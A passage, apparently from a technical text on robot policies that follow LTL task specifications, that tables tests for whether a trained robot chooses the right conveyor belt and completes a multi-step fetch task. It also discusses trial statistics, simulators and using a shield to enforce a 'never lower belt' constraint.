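| Does each skill work where the previous one ends? | Start its tests from the recorded end positions of the previous skill | The new task produces other end positions |
| Does the choice of belt depend on the hammer? | Change the last subgoal to a wrench in the lower room, then swap the two tools | The robot fails at a later choice that the test leaves out |
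| Does the robot complete the whole task? | Run 512 episodes in a simulator of this building | The simulator differs from the building |
| What happens if it fails? | Install a shield for the stairs, set a timeout and have someone ready to fetch the robot | The shield's model is wrong, or help comes too late |

The answers also depend on the robot's method. GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL can't pass the belt test with this formula. StructLTL, DeepLTL, SemLTL and LTL2Action can, but the operator still has to check that the trained policy passes it.

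The belt test is easy to run. A robot that picks at random has a 0.1% chance of choosing correctly ten times in a row. A robot that always takes the upper belt would pass those ten trials, so the operator also needs the trials with the wrench and the swapped tools. The trials don't require a simulator, because the robot can choose in the real building and a person can stop it at the start of the belt. If it chooses correctly in all 50 trials of the hammer task, the rate of wrong choices on that task is below about 6%.

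If 6% is too high, the operator can forbid the lower belt by adding G ¬lower_belt to this task. The labeling function then has to recognize the lower belt, and someone has to remove the ban when the next task requires a wrench. But the ban is a "never" requirement, so a shield can enforce it. Even a robot that considers only one subgoal at a time will then reach the room with the hammer if it completes the first subgoal.
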